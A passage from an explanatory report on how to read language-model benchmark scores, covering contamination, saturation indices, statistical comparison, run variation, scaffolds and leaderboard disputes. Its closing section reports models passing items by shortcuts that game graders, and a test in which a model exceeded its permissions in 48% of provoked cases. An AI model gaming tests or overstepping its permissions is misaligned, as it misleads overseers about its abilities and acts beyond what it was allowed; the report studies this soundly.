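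The researchers also tried a dose based on the rate of duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's real training data. They included four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR items among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored between 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 came from a fall in the clean model's score during training. The dose was realistic for each item, but MuSR problems made up 5% of the training set, which is a lot for one benchmark.

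### Why studies disagree about reworded tests

These experiments seem to conflict on whether memorising an item helps a model answer a reworded version. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, adds another negative result. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions could not answer the originals, although some models in the set scored higher on other benchmarks after training on a single exact copy of their items.

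| Study | Training stage | What the training items contained | Result on changed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pretraining | Full solutions to mathematics problems | No gain |
| *Hubble* | Pretraining | Paraphrased test questions | No gain on the original MMLU questions |
| Singh | Fine-tuning | One arbitrary fact per task | Most or all of the gain remained |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Problems with worked reasoning | Large gain on MuSR, smaller on MBPP, little or none on ZebraLogic |

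Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. In Singh's experiment, the reworded task keeps the code and the answer, so a model that has linked the code to the answer can still use that link. A model reciting a long mathematical solution depends on the original wording to start. If the numbers change, the memorised answer is also wrong, and the model can solve the problem only with a general method.

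The models' abilities differ too. Olmo 3 could already solve 66% of MuSR before the extra training, whereas Schaeffer's models could do almost no competition mathematics.

Training stage probably matters as well. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared two kinds of post-training on the same contaminated models. Supervised fine-tuning widened these models' lead over clean models only on the leaked tests. Reinforcement learning also gave them a lead, though a smaller one, on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. No study has varied model size, training stage and type of item separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

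The dispute matters to anyone who uses a paraphrased test as the clean comparison. Gemma 4 gained 10.66 points on Singh's original database tasks and 10.31 on the reworded ones. A tester who compared only the exposed model's scores on the two versions would have found an exposure effect of about a third of a point.

### Why a published score cannot be corrected by subtraction

The experiments show that subtracting a standard amount, such as 10 points, would not correct every contaminated model's score, because the effect of exposure depends on the number of copies, when the model saw them, the model's size, its later training and the form of the test. Outsiders know few of these things about a closed model. The effect also depends on what the model would have scored without exposure, since a model that would have scored 95% can gain at most 5 points.

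Developers often remove the items that a contamination filter flags and recalculate the score. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, used this method, found differences of no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, and concluded that contamination had little effect on its results. But the filter may have missed rewritten items, and the MuSR experiment shows that exposure can also raise scores on items with no duplicate in the training data.

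Removing items can also change a test's difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and are probably more likely to recur online. A model may therefore score higher on seen items just because they are easier. The paper recommends comparing seen and unseen items of equal difficulty, as measured by models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data.

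The bias can reverse if the contaminated items are harder than the rest. Suppose a model solves 56 of a test's 70 clean items and has memorised the other 30 items, which are harder. Without exposure, it would have solved 6 of those 30.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | (56 + 30) ÷ 100 | 86% |
| Remove the memorised items | 56 ÷ 70 | 80% |
| True score without exposure | (56 + 6) ÷ 100 | 62% |

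Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured the errors that contamination causes in test scores, using pairs of Hubble models trained with and without test items. They simulated MMLU tests in which 30% of the items were contaminated. When those items were chosen at random, the uncorrected score was typically wrong by 1.8 points if each had appeared once in the training data, 6.4 points if 16 times and 13.1 points if 64 or more times. The error was 0.5 points with heavy exposure to easy items only, compared with 29.2 points with heavy exposure to hard items.

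One proposal is for developers to deliberately add some test items to the training data at known rates. These items show how strongly the model's probabilities react to memorised text, so they can be used to estimate the chance that it has memorised any other item. A second model predicts whether the answer would have been right without exposure. Suppose a model gets an item right, the chance that it memorised the item is 80%, and the chance that it would have been right anyway is 40%. The item then counts as 0.52 of a correct answer (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1).

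This method reduced the typical error from 13.1 points to 1.8 under heavy random exposure. It slightly increased the error after a single copy, and an error of 15.4 points remained when the contaminated items were hard. Wei and colleagues tested the method only on exact copies, and the developer must plan for it before training.

### GSM1k, a new version of an old test

When nobody can retrain the model, the main alternative is to write a new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI built one for GSM8K, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers matched the number of steps in GSM8K's solutions, and the team selected problems so that the answers were of similar size.

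The team then checked whether the two tests were equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also each scored about the same on both tests.

Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8 points lower than on GSM8K. Some later papers, including the one by Al-Lawati and colleagues, still quote 13 points, the figure before revision. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in GSM1k at almost every model size, but the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

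One possible reason is that leading developers filtered their data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve the problems whether or not they saw them in training, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Exposure also could not have raised scores much for models that scored above 95% on GSM8K.

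Contamination does not explain every drop. Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but Math-Shepherd had a large drop despite assigning the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no drop, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. Some drops may also have occurred because developers trained on similar problems or chose the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

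### Separating exposure from difficulty

The drop between an old and a new test combines the exposure effect with any difference in difficulty:

exposure effect = model's drop − drop of comparable models that have seen neither test

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The two older models had almost no drop, so the estimated exposure effect is about 6 points. If they had dropped by 4 points, that would have meant the new test was harder, and the estimate would have been 2 points. If they had scored 1 point higher on GSM1k, the estimate would have been 7.

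The human results suggest that GSM1k is slightly easier, if anything, but with only 14 participants, the difference between 4.07 and 4.36 problems is well within chance variation.

Chance also affects Phi-2's scores. It solved a little over half the problems, which on tests of this size gives the drop a margin of error of about 4 points. If the old and new problems are equally difficult, the exposure effect could therefore be between 2 and 10 points. This estimate includes the effects of training on similar problems and of selecting models by their GSM8K scores, because the comparison cannot distinguish them from contamination. Even so, Phi-2 did about as well on the new problems as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

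Changing the numbers in existing problems takes less work than writing new ones, but it can also make the problems harder, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic did for some models. A drop in score on altered problems, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the modified olympiad problems, therefore cannot be attributed to exposure until someone shows that the new versions are no harder. If they are harder, attributing the whole drop to exposure understates the model's ability.

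### Tests newer than the model

A tester can also compare a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) did this for forecasting questions. Every model with enough questions from before its cutoff was more accurate on those than on later ones, by as much as 26 percentage points. Commercial models' lead over models run on the researchers' own computers shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions from after the cutoff.

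Forecasting is an extreme case because a model trained on news of an event has been trained on the answer, so the result does not imply a similar effect on mathematics or programming tests. Events after the training cutoff may also have been harder to predict.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related check that compares leading models' results across benchmarks to look for scores that rise unusually after a benchmark's release.

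For SWE-bench Verified, a tester could collect new issues from the same 12 projects that were fixed after a model's training cutoff, then compare the model's results on the old and new issues. A suitable reference model would be hard to find because the original fixes were public by 2023, and a model old enough to have seen none of them would solve few issues of either kind. Developers who do not know the projects could instead rate the difficulty of both sets without being told which issues are new.

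Some benchmarks avoid old items by regularly adding new ones, such as LiveBench with recently written questions and LiveCodeBench with new programming problems. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that this takes a lot of work and makes scores hard to compare over time, since a lower score in June than in January may only mean that the June questions were harder. Running the same few models on every batch would help show whether the questions had become harder, provided the models do not change. A new item can also be familiar to a model if it closely resembles an older one in the training data.

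Other benchmarks generate fresh numbers for each run, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this produces only small variations on the same problems. They kept GSM1k private instead, and promised to publish it by June 2025 or once three independently developed open models had reached 95% on it. To test closed models, they had to send the questions to the companies that ran them, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

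## Reading scores near a test's ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to its ceiling, the highest score it allows, that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation makes progress look slower than it is, because a model gets no credit for being able to solve harder items than the benchmark contains. If the items and grader are sound and the model has not seen the answers, a score near the ceiling is a minimum estimate of its ability at that kind of task.

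### Saturation, stagnation and human-level scores

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are approaching the ceiling and differ by no more than chance could explain. The ceiling may be well below 100%, for example when some items are faulty.

If the leading models have similar scores that are still far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The remaining items may require an ability that no current model has, and scores may spread out again when someone builds a better kind of model. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, as an example of stagnation that later ended.

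Models can also outscore people without saturating a benchmark. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published results from ALE-Bench, whose programming-contest tasks each produce a numerical score. Nearly half the runs beat the median human, yet the contest scores still separated the top ten systems. Those systems tied only when the grading gave no credit beyond the median human's result.

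### How quickly models use up a benchmark

The table compares early and recent top scores on four benchmarks. Both MATH scores and the early GPQA Diamond score come from Akhtar and colleagues. The recent GPQA Diamond score comes from *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi, which also notes that Anthropic considers the test saturated.

| Benchmark | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
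| MATH (competition problems) | 6.9% (2021) | 99.2% on a 500-problem subset (2025) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 38.8% (late 2023) | 94% (mid-2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |

Phan and colleagues reported the 8% on Humanity's Last Exam when they introduced the benchmark, and Anthropic reported the 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The 8% was scored without tools, so comparing the two figures overstates how much the models alone improved. The rise OpenAI reported on SWE-Bench Pro averages about seven points a month, but some of the passes were on broken items.

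In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of the group's benchmark designers, the host estimates that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, considers GPQA a success because it took about two years to saturate. Its makers had experts review each other's questions and checked that the questions were hard for experts in other fields, such as chemistry questions for physicists.

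### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues devised an index from 0 to 1 that is higher when the leading models are harder to separate. It uses the best model's score (s₁), the fifth-best model's score (s₅) and the number of items (n).

The calculation begins with an effective number of items:

n_eff = n^α

The researchers set α to 0.5, so a benchmark with 500 items counts as if it had about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and scores on the largest would otherwise have almost no uncertainty. A standard calculation would count every item, which corresponds to an α of 1.

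The next step is the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves the gap between two scores:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff ]

Dividing the actual gap by this error gives a ratio, R, and the index, S, follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, S falls towards 0. The researchers call an S below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

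Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 81% and the fifth scores 77%.

| Step | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the difference | 12.2 points | 2.6 points |
| R, for a gap of 4 points | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Band | High, almost very high | Low |

The same test, taken by the same five models, can therefore count as highly saturated or hardly saturated, depending on a setting the researchers chose for convenience. In their own sensitivity check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band when α changed from 0.5 to 1.

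The ranking of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two settings. Akhtar and colleagues add that most changes were between neighbouring bands. However, three of their five case-study benchmarks move more than one band. The table gives the published values and those the paper's formula produces when α is 1.

| Benchmark | Items | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
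|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The bands are unreliable at either setting of α. With α at 0.5, S is too high for very large benchmarks. On a test with 100,000 items, scores of 81% and 79% are more than 11 ordinary standard errors apart, but S is 0.67, or moderate saturation. With α at 1, S can be low even when a benchmark is saturated. If five equally good models differed only by independent chance errors, the best would beat the worst by about 1.6 standard errors on average. An R of 1.6 gives an S of about 0.07, in the low band, although the benchmark no longer separates the models.

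The index is useful for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their leading models cluster. To judge whether a particular benchmark is saturated, readers should look at the scores, the number of items and the ordinary margin of error.

### What the survey of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 developers' reports and from widely cited papers, and kept 60 that used only text and had usable leaderboards. With α at 0.5, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation. A different α would change the count.

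The index also covers stagnated benchmarks, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. A group of models stuck at 40% can therefore get the same value as a group that has reached 99%. LiveBench had the highest value of the five case studies when its leading models scored only about 79%.

The survey found that benchmarks with private test items were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private. If private benchmarks had a 25% chance of being saturated, half the rate of public ones, two or more of the four would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and there would appear to be no difference. Four benchmarks are too few to show that keeping test items private has no effect on saturation.

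A benchmark will saturate once models can do its tasks, even if its items stay completely private. Keeping them private mainly makes it less likely that a model learned the answers in training, so a high score is better evidence that it can do the tasks.

Older benchmarks had higher average saturation, but the trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. Part of the effect of item count comes from the formula itself, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation score even if the gap between the models stays the same. The researchers report that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated, but these also differed in age from the benchmarks they were compared with.

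### A mastered task or a worn-out test

When a group of scores is near the ceiling, the models may have mastered the task. Or the benchmark may no longer be able to reveal the weaknesses they still have, because its items are too few, too easy, faulty or too familiar.

Several checks help to distinguish the two:

- **Read the remaining failures.** If the leading models fail mostly on items with wrong keys or unfair tests, they have little left to gain. If they fail on sound items of one type, they still have a weakness that the average score hides.
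- **Write new items of the same kind and difficulty.** A model that has mastered the task should do equally well on them.
- **Extend the items slightly.** A model that solves school problems with small numbers but not with large ones has mastered less than its score suggests.
- **Measure more than pass or fail.** Two programs may both pass their tests when one runs far faster than the other.

GSM8K passes the second check for the leading models of 2024, which did about as well on the newly written GSM1k. Their high scores are good evidence that they could solve short school maths problems. SWE-bench Verified looks much more like a worn-out test, because its ceiling depends on faulty items and models have memorised some of the solutions. Hu also found that the scores of neighbouring systems in its top ten differed by less than the error in its tests.

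Akhtar and Reuel warn that saturation is most harmful when a benchmark has known validity problems, because people may wrongly conclude that the models have the ability it is meant to measure. In a safety assessment, a saturated test can also lead people to underestimate a model's ability. If two models both score 98% on a test of hazardous knowledge, the test doesn't show whether one of them could answer much more dangerous questions.

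Error rates are often easier to interpret than scores near the ceiling. A one-point rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, as does a ten-point rise from 80% to 90%. A company that runs a task a million times would have 10,000 fewer failures at 99% than at 98%, if those rates held in its own work. This reasoning requires an accurate answer key, because errors like those in MMLU's can account for the whole gain.

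### Harder items, more items and finer scores

An item separates two models only if one passes it and the other fails. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this in a formula for an item's discriminating power, d:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z is how predictable contamination or deliberate optimisation has made the item, on a scale from 0 to 1. φ is highest when difficulty equals ability, and falls when an item is much too easy or much too hard. As models improve, only the hardest items remain useful.

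Suppose two models both pass the 400 easy items in a 500-item test. Of the 100 hard items, one model passes 60 and the other 70, so their overall scores are 92% and 94%. The 10-point gap on the hard items has a standard error of about 6.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If all 500 items were as hard as those 100, the standard error would be 3 points, and the same gap would be clear evidence of a difference.

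Adding more items of the same difficulty also reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many items. More items of that difficulty don't help if every model has already reached the benchmark's ceiling.

Hu argues that much of the saturation in tests of AI agents comes from reducing each attempt to a pass or a fail. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests had discarded. Hu proposes a score based on the logarithm of the ratio between a model's result and a dated reference result, so going from twice the reference speed to four times adds as much to the score as going from four times to eight. Limits at each end keep one extreme result from dominating, and cost appears separately. This score can spare test designers from writing new tasks, but it suits only tasks with a meaningful quantity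 to measure, unlike a history question with one right answer.

Designers can also choose a type of task whose difficulty they can keep increasing. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, the model receives a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves identically. The originals range from simple utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines, and the developers could add larger ones. Even so, models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark's release. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, had expected it to be much harder for them.

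Researchers can also combine benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can follow progress for longer than any single test stays unsaturated. The combined scale still needs some unsaturated benchmarks at the top.

### The cost of hard questions and when to retire a test

Many people can write and check an easy question, but one that defeats the leading models may need one of a few specialists to write it and others equally qualified to verify the answer. The host of Epoch AI's podcast says some new benchmarks cost millions of dollars to build.

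Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of a useful test item rises faster and faster as models improve. They assume this in their formal model and support the assumption with data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour to AI developers. They also expect private companies to spend too little on good benchmarks, because most of the benefit goes to others who use the results.

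Burnham is more optimistic. If someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails, that task can become the basis of a benchmark. He recommends releasing a small set of items first to see whether models can already solve them. This avoids spending six months on a test that is already saturated when it is released, though he thinks even that result would be worth knowing. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools roughly double the speed of his own work on benchmarks.

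Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. The need can arise quickly. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, then dropped the replacement it had recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, about five months later.

A rule based on the saturation index would be unreliable, since the index for MATH-500 could be 0.92 or 0.14. A simpler rule would retire a benchmark from comparisons of leading models when the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models stays within the margin of error for, say, six months and the remaining failures are mostly on faulty items. If the failures are on sound items, progress may only have stalled, and the benchmark is worth keeping.

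Regulators often cannot update an official list of benchmarks as quickly as the tests saturate, so Akhtar and Reuel consider fixed lists especially vulnerable. A retired benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still be useful for comparing small ones, or for detecting that a new version of a model has lost an ability the old one had.

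## Comparing two models' scores

If one model scores 80% on a benchmark and another scores 77%, the first may be the better model. The gap could also come from chance, from better software around the first model, or from its developer testing many versions and publishing the best result.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's items are a sample of the items its designers could have written, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of these chance differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing it with every score. For a model that scores s on n items, each marked right or wrong:

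SE = √[ s(1 − s) / n ]

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The simplest way to compare two models is an unpaired test, which divides the gap between their scores by the standard error of the difference, √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If two models score 80% and 77% and this error is 2.6 points, the 3-point gap gives a z-score of about 1.2. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if z is 1.96 or more in either direction, which would happen by chance 5% of the time.

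### Comparing the models item by item

The unpaired test ignores the fact that both models took the same test. Suppose their results on the 500 items were as follows:

| | Model B passes | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A passes** | 370 | 30 |
| **Model A fails** | 15 | 85 |

On 455 items the models had the same result, so those items do not show which is better. A paired test uses the 45 items on which they differed. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The z-score is:

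z = (30 − 15) / √(30 + 15) ≈ 2.2

Equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about 2.5% of the time, so the same 3-point gap is now significant.

The paired test is stronger because some items are easy for both models and others are hard for both. A sample with more easy items raises both scores and barely changes the gap, but the unpaired test still includes this variation in its uncertainty. If the two models' successes were unrelated, A would pass about 92 items that B failed, B would pass about 77 that A failed, and the paired test would also give a z of 1.2.

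Miller recommends calculating in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the difference of interest. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points between models like these, a paired test needs about 780 items and an unpaired test about 2,900. Outsiders often have to use the unpaired test because developers publish only total scores.

### Related items and multiple comparisons

These formulas assume that the items are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. When Miller treated each problem and its translations as one group, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, the standard error tripled.

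The 500 items in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. If a model is unusually good at one project's code, its results on that project's items will be correlated, so a standard error of 1.8 points may be too small for a claim about Python projects in general. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a z-score of 2.2 falls to 1.1.

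Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons.

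### Variation between runs

A model's score also varies from run to run, even on the same items. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one scaffold.

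The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs of the same setup has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A developer who changes a model and sees its score rise by 2 or 3 points may be seeing only chance variation.

A model's score varies between runs because it sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same item. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of a mid-range model five times. Of the 32 test points, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

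When a model attempts each item once, the standard error already includes both the randomness in its answers and the luck of which items are in the test. Averaging several runs reduces only the randomness in the answers. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Averaging two runs reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more items.

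Lowering the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found just as much variation at 0, although in theory that setting makes a model's output repeatable. Rounding and parallel processing are part of the reason. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. A version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding solved 31.4% of the items at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

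### How run conditions move scores

Bjarnason and colleagues' results also show how much a scaffold matters, since they ran the same models on the same items with both scaffolds. These are the averages over ten runs at the recommended temperatures:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2's lead | 32.1 points | 0.5 points |

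Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote. R2E-Gym has more features, and the developers of the fine-tuned Qwen model had used it in training. Using one scaffold for every model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the scaffold may suit one model much better than another.

The same problem led to a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game became too long.

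OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that its settings were closer to how people use its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

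ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives these scores for a later model at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old messages.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
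| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the standard software, but with the adapter the model came close to the maximum score even at the lowest effort setting. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,300 with the adapter, compared with $26,100 with the standard software.

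GPT-6.2 Astra raised both scores in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with the adapter. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that it scored 70.3% on the standard software.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The standard software tests what a model can do when it can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapter tests what the model can do with its developer's own memory features, which is closer to what a customer gets. Comparing one model's score from the adapter with another's from the standard software does not show how the two models compare under either condition.

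Tables published at model launches often mix scores from different sources. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in one week of September 2026. The developers had tested their own new models but copied many of their competitors' scores from leaderboards or other companies' announcements. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's.

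The difference was larger on AutomationBench. Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% and 46.7%. Opus 5 was ahead in both tables, but comparing its score from Anthropic's table with GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta's would wrongly put GPT-5.6 Sol almost 20 points ahead.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the versions' true score, or about 3 points too high.

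| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |

The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

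*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published a rating only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories between January and March 2025 and concluded that only certain developers knew they could test privately. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the arena.

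To measure the benefit of submitting several versions of a model to a leaderboard, researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. Identical models with that margin would differ by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance, but it shows that a developer can gain a few places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

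LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the paper. It pointed out that the claimed 100-point benefit came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation. The paper also gives inconsistent results for this simulation, with a benefit of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as people cast new votes. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024.

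LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of the benefit that comes from luck, but developers still benefit from choosing the version that voters like best. LMArena considers this choice a good use of the site because it helps developers find their best models. However, the version that wins the most votes may not be the best at other work. When Singh and colleagues added arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a test built from arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that this test was judged by a model rather than by human voters.

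The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first response for ignoring the unpublished scores of withdrawn versions. Readers could learn from those scores how many versions a developer had tried before a rating was published. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

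The same bias can affect any benchmark if a developer tries many prompts, scaffolds or versions and chooses the one that scores best. Testing the chosen one again on new items gives an unbiased score.

### Answers obtained by shortcut

A model can sometimes pass an item without doing the task, either by finding the answer or by satisfying the grader in a way its designers did not intend. This raises the score and can distort a comparison, because some models do it more than others. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast episode about recent cases, lists reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, including Anthropic's investigation of BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark.

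OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test is designed to provoke this behaviour, so these rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary benchmark runs.

Testers who find runs in which a model took a shortcut can correct the score in several ways. Suppose a model passed 400 of 500 items, and testers find from the records that it took a shortcut on 20 of them.

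| Correction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 ÷ 500 | 80.0% |
| Count the 20 as failures | 380 ÷ 500 | 76.0% |
| Leave out the 20 items | 380 ÷ 480 | 79.2% |
| Remove the shortcut and repeat the 20 items, of which the model passes 12 | 392 ÷ 500 | 78.4% |

Counting the 20 items as failures may make the score too low, because the model might have solved some of them properly. Counting them this way is reasonable if the benchmark is also meant to measure whether the model follows instructions. Leaving the items out changes the test, and makes the score too high if the model took shortcuts mainly on hard items. Repeating the items gives the best estimate of ability.

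All three corrections depend on finding the shortcuts, which is difficult if the tester has kept only the final answers. Preventing shortcuts is more reliable. For example, Epoch AI removes later code changes from its copies of the SWE-bench projects.

### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

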